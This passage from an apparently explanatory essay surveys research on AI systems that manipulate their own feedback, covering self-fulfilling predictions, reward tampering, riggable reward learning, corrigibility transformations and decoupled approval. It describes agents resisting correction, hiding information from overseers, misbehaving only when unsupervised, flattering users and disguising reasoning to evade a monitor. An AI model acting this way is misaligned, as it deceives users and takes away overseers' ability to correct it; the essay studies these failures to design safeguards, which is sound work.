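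The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because a hypothesis with 1% of the weight barely affects what the system does and may be unable to cause much feedback at first. This is presumably why Demski specifies that it needs enough initial weight. But it could gain that weight through ordinary accurate predictions and become self-reinforcing later. The calculation is also too optimistic in that a system may contain several manipulative hypotheses. The ones that trainers catch least often will grow fastest, so the catch rate will tend to fall from its level early in training.

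### Hypotheses as traders in a market

Demski's preferred model for correcting hypotheses is logical induction, the market in which small programs trade shares in statements. Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed it to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has checked, such as a claim about a digit of π too distant to compute. *Stuff That's Happened*, a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, calls the shares "mathematical truth futures".

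A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement turns out to be true, so a price of 0.7 represents a probability of 70%. The method sets prices so that no reasonably fast trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A trader could exploit any predictable pattern of errors in the prices for as long as it lasted, so such patterns have to disappear.

Trainers can cancel out a trader they distrust by adding one that makes the opposite trades. If the distrusted trader buys 30 shares in "this user wants me to decide", the new one sells 30, and the price stays where the other traders would have put it. This works only while the new trader has money. If the distrusted trader's statements keep coming true, perhaps because its earlier influence made them true, the new trader loses on every bet exactly what the distrusted one gains. The trainers would have to keep giving the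 new trader money. Demski mentions the more direct option of letting trainers change the traders' weights.

The market also has to find its prices. How much the traders buy depends on the price, and the price depends on how much they buy, so the method searches for a fixed point, a set of prices at which the two agree. When people react to the prices as well, a statement about their behaviour can have several self-confirming answers. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run seems likely. If the AI announces a probability $p$, the actual probability becomes

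$$f(p)=p-\tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

If the newspaper publishes a forecast of 10%, the chance of a run becomes 10%, and the same holds for 60% and 90%. All three forecasts would be accurate, so the AI can't choose between them on accuracy alone, but they lead to very different outcomes for the bank. Demski points out that the original paper on logical induction does not specify how the market should choose among fixed points, and that a system could make this choice in pursuit of a goal.

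### Why deleting a hypothesis teaches the system nothing

The simplest penalty is deletion. Suppose a system contains four manipulative hypotheses with a weight of 0.1 each, and harmless ones with a combined weight of 0.6. The trainers find one of the four and delete it. The remaining weights add up to 0.9, so the system divides each by 0.9 to make them add up to 1 again. This raises the weight of each surviving manipulative hypothesis from 0.1 to about 0.111.

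| | Before | After deleting one | If the system also halves the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each surviving manipulative hypothesis | 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.067 |
| All manipulative hypotheses | 0.4 | 0.333 | 0.2 |
| Harmless hypotheses | 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.8 |

The total weight on manipulation falls only because one hypothesis was deleted. The other three manipulative hypotheses, which might be near copies of it, gain weight in the same proportion as the harmless ones. If there were a thousand near copies, the trainers would have to find them all. The last column shows what would happen if the system treated the deletion as a sign that similar hypotheses were also bad, and halved their weights before dividing.

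Demski found the same weakness in Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction whose hypotheses are all possible computer programs. Ideally, deleting one program would cast doubt on others that begin with the same code, but those programs gain weight like all the rest. Solomonoff induction has good guarantees about how quickly it learns to predict what it observes, but no such guarantees for what it learns from feedback about its own hypotheses.

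Demski proposes process-level feedback, which covers how a system reached an answer as well as whether the answer was good. Trainers might tell the assistant not to infer what users want from requests that its own behaviour brought about, even when the inference is correct. They could also give examples of good and bad reasoning. The system would learn from these examples which kinds of hypothesis are bad and give them less weight, including hypotheses the trainers had never examined.

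The part of the system that does this generalising could also go wrong. In a two-layer design, the first layer would contain hypotheses about the world, and the second would contain hypotheses about which of those are harmful. The trainers' feedback would correct the first layer, but if the second contained a hypothesis that classed flattery as harmless, nothing would correct it. Adding a third layer would only move the problem to that layer. Demski therefore wants the feedback to apply to the whole system, including the part that learns from feedback.

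This is hard to express mathematically, because the hypotheses have to be used to evaluate each other and themselves. How much the system should trust a hypothesis may depend on what that same hypothesis implies about which hypotheses to trust. A single observation would strengthen some hypotheses, which would then strengthen the ones they support, and so on. Demski says it "seems quite unclear" how this should work.

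### A model that trainers can correct at every level

Demski sketched a system called recursive quantilizers to show that his requirements could be met. A quantilizer chooses cautiously, by picking at random from the top fraction of its options. It needs a value function to rank the options, a mostly safe source of options, and a number that sets the size of the top fraction. Any of these might be wrong, so in Demski's model other quantilizers choose them, further quantilizers choose what those quantilizers need, and so on without end.

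To make this manageable, Demski puts everything into packages of a single type. Each package contains a value function, a source of options, a fraction and an output, such as a plan. The model draws three packages at random from a population, then chooses a new package using the value function from the first, the source from the second and the fraction from the third. Repeating this many times produces a new population, which produces another in the same way. If the population eventually stops changing, more levels would make no difference, and the system can draw a package from it and use the plan inside.

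Different starting populations can lead to different final ones, so trainers steer the system by changing its beliefs about which starting population is right. They can comment on a plan, on the values used to rank it, or on how the system came to have those values. The system treats each comment as evidence about the starting population.

Demski then found that harmful packages in the starting population could escape the penalty by choosing successors that look innocent but contain subtle bugs serving the same purpose, and then disappearing. When the trainers examined the final population, the packages responsible would be gone. The trainers could penalise them in the starting population instead, but nothing selected that population, so the system would not learn to distrust whatever tends to select harmful packages, and the trainers would be back to deleting them one at a time. Developers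 who train a model on the outputs of an earlier one might face a similar difficulty, because inspecting the new model would not reveal the part of the old one that distorted the data.

Demski considered a possible repair, which was to allow only starting populations that already reproduce themselves exactly. A harmful package could not vanish from such a population, and a penalty against it would also count against the packages that help to select it. But he knew no way to find these populations without running the process, which would also run any harmful code, and he called the repair "annoyingly non-constructive". He thought it an even more serious shortcoming that the model's rule for converting comments into evidence never changes. Even if the system learned to understand people better, it would not reinterpret their earlier comments. It would need to reinterpret them if it discovered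 that one of its hypotheses had influenced the trainers when they made those comments.

### Whether people can judge the reasoning

The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, questioned whether people could give good feedback about such abstract matters. People thinking about how a system should learn often miss considerations that would be obvious to them in a particular case. For example, a trainer might approve the principle that an assistant should trust the preferences of its most experienced users, then object on meeting a user whom the assistant had made dependent on it. The newsletter also raised a concern about Demski's model taking in all its feedback at the start, when people find it hardest to anticipate what will go wrong.

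Demski agrees that people can comment on only a few levels, which is why he wants lessons learned at one level to carry over to the others. People then have fewer judgements to make, but a mistaken judgement spreads as far as a good one. Another commenter proposed having an earlier version of the model help the human judges. The judges would then understand more of the model's reasoning, but a self-reinforcing hypothesis might already have a lot of weight in the earlier version and so influence its own evaluation.

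The newsletter also argued that Demski was asking for more than safety requires. In its view, a system with a reasonable idea of what it means to be helpful or corrigible would probably be fine, even if it could not learn at every level. That seems right for mistakes that people will later notice and correct, but it is less reassuring for self-reinforcing hypotheses, because they change the people who would have to notice the mistake.

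### Penalties that training may undo

Even if trainers have perfect judgement, their corrections might not last, because further training may work around them, as the commenter on Demski's complete feedback warned. If a hypothesis's odds grow by a factor of 1.5 each round, as in the earlier example, they recover from a halving in less than two rounds and from a hundredfold cut in 12. A single penalty therefore achieves very little, so the trainers have to keep penalising the hypothesis for as long as training continues or remove whatever makes it successful.

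The same commenter made an exception for cases with several fixed points. Someone who expects to stand up, and therefore does, has predicted correctly, as has someone who expects to stay seated and does. Training for accuracy doesn't push a system towards either prediction, so trainers can favour one without the accuracy training working against that choice.

Some manipulative hypotheses predict only as well as an alternative, while others predict better. Suppose that "users want to decide for themselves" and "users want the assistant to decide" would each come true if the assistant acted on it. If both would predict equally well, trainers can favour the first and expect the change to last. But dependent users may be more predictable, which would make the second hypothesis more accurate. The commenter did not think that learning of this kind would favour hypotheses that make the world easier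 to predict. Research on scoring rules shows that whether it does depends on how the system learns.

### Scoring predictions that affect their own outcome

A scoring rule assigns a reward or penalty to a forecast based on the outcome. A rule is proper if an honest forecast has the best expected score, assuming the forecast cannot affect the outcome. A common example is the Brier score, which penalises a forecast by the squared difference between it and the outcome, so a 90% forecast receives a penalty of 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it doesn't.

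The bank example shows what can happen when the assumption fails. The figures below follow from the formula for how readers react.

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected Brier penalty | Penalty minus unavoidable uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 | 0 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 | 0.003 |

An AI that understood its influence and minimised its expected penalty would announce that a run was certain. That forecast is inaccurate, and it is the worst of these forecasts for the bank. But announcing it makes the outcome easier to predict, which lowers the AI's expected penalty by more than the small inaccuracy raises it.

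Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence the world, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never exactly honest unless it rules out some outcome. In their simulations with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

When there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, a scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to an honest one. But such a rule rewards accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. This is like paying a human expert millions of dollars for a forecast near two-thirds and a few cents for one near a half. The rule would also make the AI prefer either the highest or the lowest self-confirming forecast. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the error in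 the best-scoring forecast, and the smallest error that a rule can guarantee grows with the forecast's influence.

A forecaster can also improve its score by steering a decision. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) consider a forecaster that finds traffic on Route A hard to predict. It can forecast a terrible jam there, so that every driver takes Route B, and then predict Route B accurately. In a numerical version, one option succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%, and a decision-maker picks whichever has the higher forecast. Honest forecasts lead to the first option and an expected Brier penalty of 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the first option succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision-maker picks the second and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19. Because nobody tries the first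 option, there is no outcome to show that its forecast was false.

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot reward correct forecasts in all situations of this kind. One of the two solutions they offer is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well the decision turned out, with a small bonus for accuracy. The forecaster gains nothing by steering the decision-maker to a worse option. But this requires a reliable measure of what the decision-maker wants, and human feedback is often a substitute for such a measure.

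Their other remedy is to subtract the uncertainty that even a perfect forecaster could not have avoided. As the last column of the bank table shows, all the honest forecasts then score better than the false one, so the AI gains nothing by making the world more predictable. However, the trainers have to estimate this uncertainty, and Boeken and colleagues' estimators need at least two outcomes observed under the same forecast. That is possible for traffic but difficult for the collapse of a particular bank. The correction also leaves the 10% and 90% forecasts tied.

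Another option is to have forecasters compete in a zero-sum contest, where one forecaster's gain is another's loss. A forecaster that steers the decision towards an easy question makes the question easy for its rival too, so it gains no advantage. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proves that this removes the incentive to influence the decision and lets the decision-maker identify and choose the action they most prefer. In toy-environment experiments, training on the zero-sum objective could also eliminate manipulative behaviour the system had already learned. This is more encouraging than the results for penalties, because the trainers changed the incentive and did not have to recognise the manipulation.

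### Choosing between self-confirming answers

All these rules assume that the forecaster considers how its forecast will change the outcome, but a learning algorithm can ignore that effect. It observes what happened after its last forecast, treats the result as fixed and moves its next forecast closer to it. In the bank example, a forecast of 70% leads to an actual chance of 71.8%. If the learner adopts that figure and repeats the process, it ends up at 90%. If it starts at 50%, it ends up at 10%. The commenter was right about this type of learner, because it becomes honest either way without ever comparing the two answers and picking the one that is easier to predict.

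Oesterheld and colleagues reach a similar result for prediction markets, where prices settle near a fixed point if each trader has only a small share of the market. This suggests limiting the weight of any single hypothesis, a safeguard that does not depend on detecting manipulation. But the limit would not stop many similar hypotheses from gaining weight together if they all made the same bet and people's reaction to the price made it come true.

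Under these methods, whether the learner predicts a 10% or a 90% chance of a bank run depends on where it happened to start. Demski thinks that a system that ignored the effects of its own predictions would be relatively safe, but that it could accidentally make harmful self-fulfilling prophecies if many people trusted it. He would prefer a system that showed its users when several answers were possible and let them make the important choices.

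In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) worries that a capable system could learn to exploit any freedom to choose. In his example, a founder asks an AI how likely her start-up is to succeed. Investors will read the answer, and forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true. Heitzig would have the AI report a set of probabilities, using a rule fixed in advance. The AI starts with the probability of success if it gave no answer, then adds every probability that could result if people acted on some part of the set so far. It repeats this step until there is nothing new to add.

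With no answer, the founder has a 40% chance of success. This is below the 80% threshold above which optimism sustains itself, so the set extends downwards. It covers 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values up to 40%, and never reaches 80% or 90%. Another version of the rule starts with all the self-confirming answers and produces a range from 10% to 90%. That range treats the answers equally but gives the founder very little information. People have to decide which version to use, and the AI has to predict how readers would react to many reports that it will never give. Nobody can check those predictions against outcomes, and Heitzig lists this as an open problem.

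In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor on a fixed dataset, so that the effects of its answers never count for or against it during training. A separate program would choose among self-fulfilling answers using written rules that people can inspect. In the bank example, the predictor would work out the consequences of each announcement, and the program could choose the 10% forecast as the least harmful. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, provided that dangerous predictors are rare at every level of accuracy and that training does not happen to favour them.

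Under this design, a hypothesis cannot gain weight during training by making its own predictions come true. The predictor can still influence its successors, because Bengio and colleagues allow later training runs to include observations of what happened after earlier predictions. If people have come to rely on an assistant by then, the new data will accurately show that they want it to decide for them.

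## Judging plans by the present reward function

An agent that judges its plans by its present standard, instead of by the ratings it will receive, gains nothing from changing that standard. The AI in the earlier example runs a trading firm and could alter the function that computes the firm's profit. If the AI chooses plans by predicting what the function will return and maximising that figure, it will rate highly a plan to make the function return a billion dollars. But if it predicts what will happen to the firm and applies the present function to that future, it will find that altering the function earns the firm nothing extra.

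An observation-utility agent scores predicted outcomes with its present utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a value. The commenter who discussed complete feedback with Demski suggested that such agents could, in principle, avoid the problems Demski attributes to reinforcement learning, namely seizing the reward channel and manipulating people. In an earlier essay, *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski accepted that these agents have no incentive to manipulate their own scoring function. But he noted that the function has to define "how much the human likes the plan" somehow, and an agent can usually manipulate that.

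### Tracing incentives through a diagram

Everitt and colleagues analyse these designs with causal influence diagrams. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds the rewards it maximises, and circles everything else. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. An agent, however capable, can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. A path shows only that an incentive is possible, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another. If every path from something to the rewards passes through the agent's later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to learn more from it.

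Their running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds. Two settings determine the reward for each rock and each diamond, and the agent can switch either one between +1 and −1 by stepping on a tile. At the start the settings are wrong, with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. A user stands on the agent's direct route and corrects both settings if the agent passes. A standard agent maximises

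$$\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

where $S_t$ is the position of the objects at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ is the pair of settings at that time. A path runs from the agent's first action through the later settings to the later rewards. The best plan for this agent is to change both settings to +1 and collect rocks and diamonds alike.

### Agents that do and do not anticipate their own changes

A present-reward-function agent that makes a decision at time $k$ maximises

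$$\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

so it scores every future with the settings it has at that moment. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's designs for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. The change cuts the arrow from later settings to the score. But later settings also determine what the agent will do later, and so where the rocks and diamonds end up. Whether this matters depends on how the agent plans.

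Suppose the grid holds two rocks and one diamond, and only their final position counts. Under the present reward function, two rocks in the goal area are worth 2 points. If the user corrects the agent, it will deliver the diamond instead, which is worth −1 under the same function. An agent that anticipates this change will walk around the user, because doing so gains it 3 points. The agent therefore has an incentive to preserve its reward function, including the designers' mistakes, even though it has no incentive to inflate its rewards.

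An agent that ignores later changes to its settings plans as if it would always follow the present ones. It expects a score of 2 whether or not it passes the user, so it has no reason to make a detour. It takes the direct route, the user corrects it, and it gathers diamonds. In the diagram of its objective, no path runs from the later settings to the score, so the agent has no incentive to change the settings or to resist correction. It has no incentive to seek correction either, so if the user stood off to one side, it would gather rocks. It would also do nothing to protect its settings from an accident. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two agents depends on whether protecting the reward function matters more than letting the user change it.

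The training algorithm may influence what kind of agent results. According to analyses that Everitt and colleagues cite, some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may naturally produce agents that anticipate how they will change. The same analyses suggest that Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the action it rates highest at every later step, may naturally produce agents that ignore these changes.

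Both designs assume that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect it, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The privacy assumption is hard to satisfy when the reward function is a person's opinion. A user won over by an assistant may also buy something or recommend the assistant to friends. If the assistant's present objective rewards those results, the assistant has a reason to change the user's opinion even if it ignores the user's later ratings.

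### Treating feedback as evidence

An agent can also assume that there is one correct reward function, which the agent cannot change, and treat each correction as evidence about that function. Feedback then affects the agent's score only by informing its later decisions. The agent has no reason to arrange flattering feedback, because feedback it has arranged gives it no information about the reward function. In the grid, the agent goes to the user as soon as possible to find out what to collect.

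The agent's remaining incentive is to get more information, which is usually what designers want. But Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user to learn more about the user's preferences. The agent will also ignore a correction it considers uninformative, and it may be wrong about that.

The agent needs a model of how likely people are to give each kind of feedback. Suppose it thinks a plan is equally likely to be good or bad, and its model is that people approve of 90% of good plans and 10% of bad ones. When its user approves, the agent becomes 90% confident that the plan is good. But if the agent presented the plan so persuasively that the user would have approved either way, it should have stayed at 50%. The agent cannot learn the right model from experience, because it never observes the correct reward function, so its designers have to specify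 the model. One common choice is to assume that people act roughly rationally to get what they want, but this may not be true of people the agent has manipulated.

### Learners that steer what they learn

Two definitions make it possible to test whether an agent can gain by influencing what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions, given everything the agent has done and observed. The process is unriggable if the average reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows. In symbols,

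$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\,E[R\mid h]$$

must be equal for every policy $\pi$, where $h$ is a complete history of actions and observations. This must also hold from any point partway through. If it fails, the process is riggable.

A stricter condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, which means that facts about the environment settle the reward function and the agent can only discover them:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

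Here $\mu$ stands for a possible environment. The history can change the agent's belief about which environment it is in, but it cannot change an environment's reward function.

In Armstrong and colleagues' main example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its standard. Being a banker is easier, so the banker standard yields 10 points and the doctor standard only 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child loses a point for asking the mother.

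| Choice | Score by the banker standard | Score by the doctor standard | Standard the child adopts | Score the child expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the mother is worse by both standards, but the child asks her anyway because it compares the 9 it would get as a banker with the 1 it would get as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent never makes this kind of sacrifice under an unriggable process, but that any riggable process can lead to one if its reward functions are suitably relabelled.

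If the parents always agree and the child does not know their answer, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. An agent can still manipulate a process that is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it earns a point if its opponent wins. The chance that it will end up with a reward for white winning is 50% with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

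### Asking what people would have said otherwise

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by using counterfactual feedback, meaning the feedback people would have given if the agent had behaved differently. Suppose an agent is told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now. It can write in the envelope itself. If designers instead tell it to maximise the reward that someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, it can still write in the envelope, but doing so doesn't change which reward it is meant to maximise.

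Designers choose a harmless default policy, and the agent optimizes the reward function it would have learned by following that policy. Its actual actions cannot change what would have happened under the default policy, so the diagram has no path from those actions to the reward function. The agent still has an incentive to find out what feedback people would have given.

Armstrong and colleagues compared an ordinary learner with a counterfactual agent on a grid containing money, worth 10 by a banker standard, and a stethoscope, worth 1 by a doctor standard. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1. The default policy was to ask the mother which standard applied, so her answer counted as correct. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary learner avoided asking. Without an answer, it gave each standard half the weight, so it went for the money, expecting a score of 4.9, but scored −0.1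 by the doctor standard. The counterfactual agent went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9. When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary learner asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 but averaged 2.45 by the mother's standard, while the counterfactual agent averaged 5.0.

Everitt and colleagues think this approach has an advantage over treating feedback as evidence, because the agent can learn from experience how people update the reward function, provided they would update it the same way under the default policy. But the agent may ignore a real correction if the user discovered the fault only because of something the agent did. The user would not have made that correction under the default policy, so the agent has no reason to follow it. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be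 riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance.

Everitt and colleagues suggest a combination in which the agent learns through an uninfluenceable process but ignores the possibility that people might later change that process. If the learning went wrong, people could replace the process with one that follows the current reward function, and the agent would have no incentive to stop them.

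### Rewarding an agent for accepting updates

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts with almost any goal and constructs a version that accepts updates, including shutdown, sent through designated channels. The agent first gets the option to refuse any update at no cost. It then has no reason to spend effort on preventing updates. Next, Hudson replaces its reward with

$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q_G(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot\mathbb{I}(i=1)$$

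where $a$ is an action in situation $s$, and $i$ is 1 if the agent accepts updates while taking it and 0 if it refuses them. $Q_G(s,a_0)$ is the total reward that the agent could expect under the original goal if it took the action and refused updates. The last term is a small bonus, $\delta$, for accepting them. The agent therefore receives credit as if it had refused, even when it accepts. It gets the whole reward immediately, so it has no later reward to protect.

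In Hudson's example, an agent must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and it can detour to press a button that disables such requests. The values below are invented and use a bonus of 1.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 4 | 11 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
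| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 10 |

If the designers only banned refusal and kept the original goal, the agent would press the button, because 9 is more than 4. After the transformation, its best option is to go directly and accept shutdown.

Hudson proves that this works for every goal that does not include its own preservation as an end in itself. Until the first update request, the transformed agent achieves the original goal as well as the original agent would. The proof assumes that an action has the same effects whichever of the two goals the agent has. Hudson also proves that an agent that has learned to value the rewards themselves still has no incentive to alter its own goal, because it receives each reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out.

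In a grid experiment with 64 training runs per method, the agent received a shutdown request 90% of the time it crossed an active tile. With only the legitimate shutdown tile active, the transformed agent accepted shutdown in 92% of runs. Under each of the four alternatives, which included rewarding the agent for shutting down, it accepted in at most 10% of runs. An agent that could not refuse shutdown pressed the disabling button in 80% of runs.

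In another experiment, agents earned rewards for picking fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that made them pick only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, the agent that could not refuse updates learned to misbehave where it would not be corrected, picking an average of 5.2 unripe fruits unsupervised and only 0.3 supervised. The transformed agent accepted 98% of updates, though an agent given a large reward for being updated accepted 96%. Hudson also applied the transformation to language models through the prompt alone, which drastically reduced how often they disguised their reasoning to avoid being caught and shut down by a monitor.

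The transformation is less effective against feedback manipulation than against resistance to correction. Apart from accepting updates, the transformed agent favours the same actions as it would under its original goal. If that goal is to get high ratings, the agent will still flatter whenever flattery is rated higher than honest work, though it will accept a correction if someone sends one. Hudson also notes that the transformation does not discourage ways of preventing updates that leave the agent's reward unchanged, and recommends making any interference reduce that reward at least slightly. This is difficult to do when the interference is only a reassuring sentence at the end of a report.

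### Applying the present standard to training

These proofs concern agents that have the objective their designers specified. Training may not produce such an agent, and Everitt and colleagues leave aside what a trained system ends up pursuing. Training could also reinforce tampering that the agent came across by chance and would never have planned.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method that judges an agent's training by the agent's present standard. When a reward differs from what the agent's reward model predicted, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it. It then scores both copies' behaviour using the original agent's reward model and its estimates of future reward. If the copy trained with the experience scores lower, the method discards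 the experience.

The paper's version of rocks and diamonds has a switch that raises the observed reward for rocks from −1 to +10. An ordinary agent learns to exploit the switch. The filtered agent's reward model still values rocks at −1, so the method predicts that learning from the +10 would make the agent's behaviour worse, and the agent doesn't learn from it. Across four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, filtered agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual.

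The method has to forecast behaviour many training steps ahead. Opryshko and colleagues found that comparing behaviour before and after a single step was unreliable, because by the time the agent's behaviour changed, its own estimates already favoured the exploit. Giving suspect experiences a large negative reward also worked less well than discarding them. The penalties discouraged the copies from learning the exploit, so the check could no longer show where new experiences of that kind would lead.

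The filter depends on the initial reward model, which has to learn from data free of exploits. Without this early training, the filter gave no protection. In one simple task, 300 training steps on such data were enough in every run. If the agent's estimate of how well any behaviour truly performs is always within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, the filter never accepts an experience that would make performance worse by more than $2\varepsilon$. But Opryshko and colleagues warn that if the reward model starts out wrong, the filter can entrench bad preferences. It could then reject a valid correction for the same reason that the agent in the grid walks around the user. For a system that learns from human ratings, the initial data would have to come from people it had not manipulated.

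### Where the standard comes from

If an agent is supposed to build a bridge but scores what its camera shows, it can get a high score by playing a video of a bridge to the camera. Everitt and colleagues describe a remedy in which the reward function scores the agent's beliefs about the world instead. An agent that knows it is watching a video will not believe it has built a bridge. For this to work, the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and the agent's observations must sometimes reveal whether it has completed the task.

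Trainers also have to teach the agent what a bridge is. Demski points out that if they use labelled examples, the concept "whatever the trainers labelled as a bridge" will always fit at least as well as the intended one. More examples cannot separate the two concepts, because trainers cannot label the same example both ways. Similarly, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* finds that an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes can never rule out the reward hypothesis by observation.

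Demski suggests asking people to judge invented examples, such as a bridge in an imaginary world with no one to label it. This would separate the two concepts, but people would have to understand the AI's model of the world well enough to judge its examples.

The commenter's suggestion therefore removes the incentive for some kinds of manipulation but not others. An observation-utility agent gains nothing by tampering with its own scoring function. But if that function gives a high value to futures in which users are satisfied, it will do so even when the agent has manipulated them into being satisfied. Designers could make the function refer to what users want today, or to what they would have wanted without the agent's influence, but the agent might then disregard what users learn later.

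### When people have good reason to change their minds

Suppose a charity director wants to fund schools, but an AI's honest research would convince her that malaria nets do more good. The AI scores plans by her present preference. If it anticipates that she would change its goal after seeing the research, it has an incentive to hide it from her. If it ignores future changes to its goal, it has no such incentive and will switch to nets when she changes the goal, but it also has no particular reason to show her the research.

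A counterfactual agent whose default policy is to do nothing will keep funding schools, because the director would not have changed her mind without its research. Its designers could include honest research in the default policy, but they would have to decide in advance which kinds of influence to allow. An AI that treats the director's opinions as evidence about a fixed target could give more weight to her later opinion, provided its model distinguishes a director who is informed from one it has merely persuaded.

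Hudson says one reason people might want to change an AI's goal is new information from the AI itself. The transformed agent would accept the director's update whether she had read honest research or a slanted summary. To treat the two cases differently, it would need some version of Demski's selective trust in future feedback and a workable concept of manipulation.

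## Decoupled approval and the tampering detector

An objective that makes tampering pointless helps only if training produces an agent with that objective. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) focused instead on the training algorithm. They asked which behaviour it reinforces when the agent can influence every channel that carries its feedback. In their method, decoupled approval, the agent carries out one action while an overseer judges another. They also tested a more obvious remedy, a trained detector that penalises tampering, but it failed badly.

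### Judging one action while taking another

Approval is an overseer's judgement of how good an action is, including its expected later consequences. A chess coach can approve of a sacrifice right away because the coach sees where it leads. Since approval already accounts for the future, training can be myopic, meaning it adjusts each action using only that action's own rating. A myopically trained agent gains nothing by preparing to tamper later, but it still gains if a single action corrupts the rating that immediately follows it.

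Uesato and colleagues imagine an agent that describes each action to its overseer and waits for a rating before acting, so the action cannot corrupt that rating. But the overseer would have to rate every action quickly enough to keep up with the agent.

Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other, called the query. Training then makes the query more or less likely, depending on the rating. If the action the agent carried out inflates the rating, the benefit goes to whatever action it happened to ask about.

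The idea had several forerunners. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) pointed out that an ordinary reinforcement learner learns a situation's reward only by being in it. If a situation inflates its own reward, nothing the agent learns elsewhere contradicts the inflated figure. They proposed that agents learn about situations from a distance, for example from stories or a person's careful evaluation of some other situation. Christiano had suggested training agents on approval of actions they might take. Armstrong had co-designed a question-answering system that trains only on answers its supervisor has not seen, an approach related to his counterfactual feedback.

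### Why the corruption cancels

In a situation $s$, the agent draws an action $a$ and a query $k$ from its policy $\pi_\theta$. It carries out $a$, which changes the situation to $s'$. The overseer's true approval of the query is $\delta(s,k)$, but the agent receives

$$\tilde d=\delta(s,k)+c_{s'}$$

where $c_{s'}$ is the corruption. The policy-gradient version of the algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters by

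$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If the agent always asked about the action it carried out, this would be the ordinary policy gradient with approval as the reward.

The formula for $\tilde d$ contains an important assumption. Tampering can add any amount to a rating, but it has to add the same amount whatever the query. Pressing a button that adds ten points to every rating would satisfy this condition. The average adjustment, leaving out $\alpha$, is then

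$$E\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]+E[c_{s'}]\;E\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]$$

The corruption separates out as a factor of its own because the agent draws $a$ and $k$ independently, so the query carries no information about whether the agent has just tampered. The factor beside it is zero. The probabilities of all possible queries add up to 1, so a change that makes some queries more likely must make others less likely by the same total amount:

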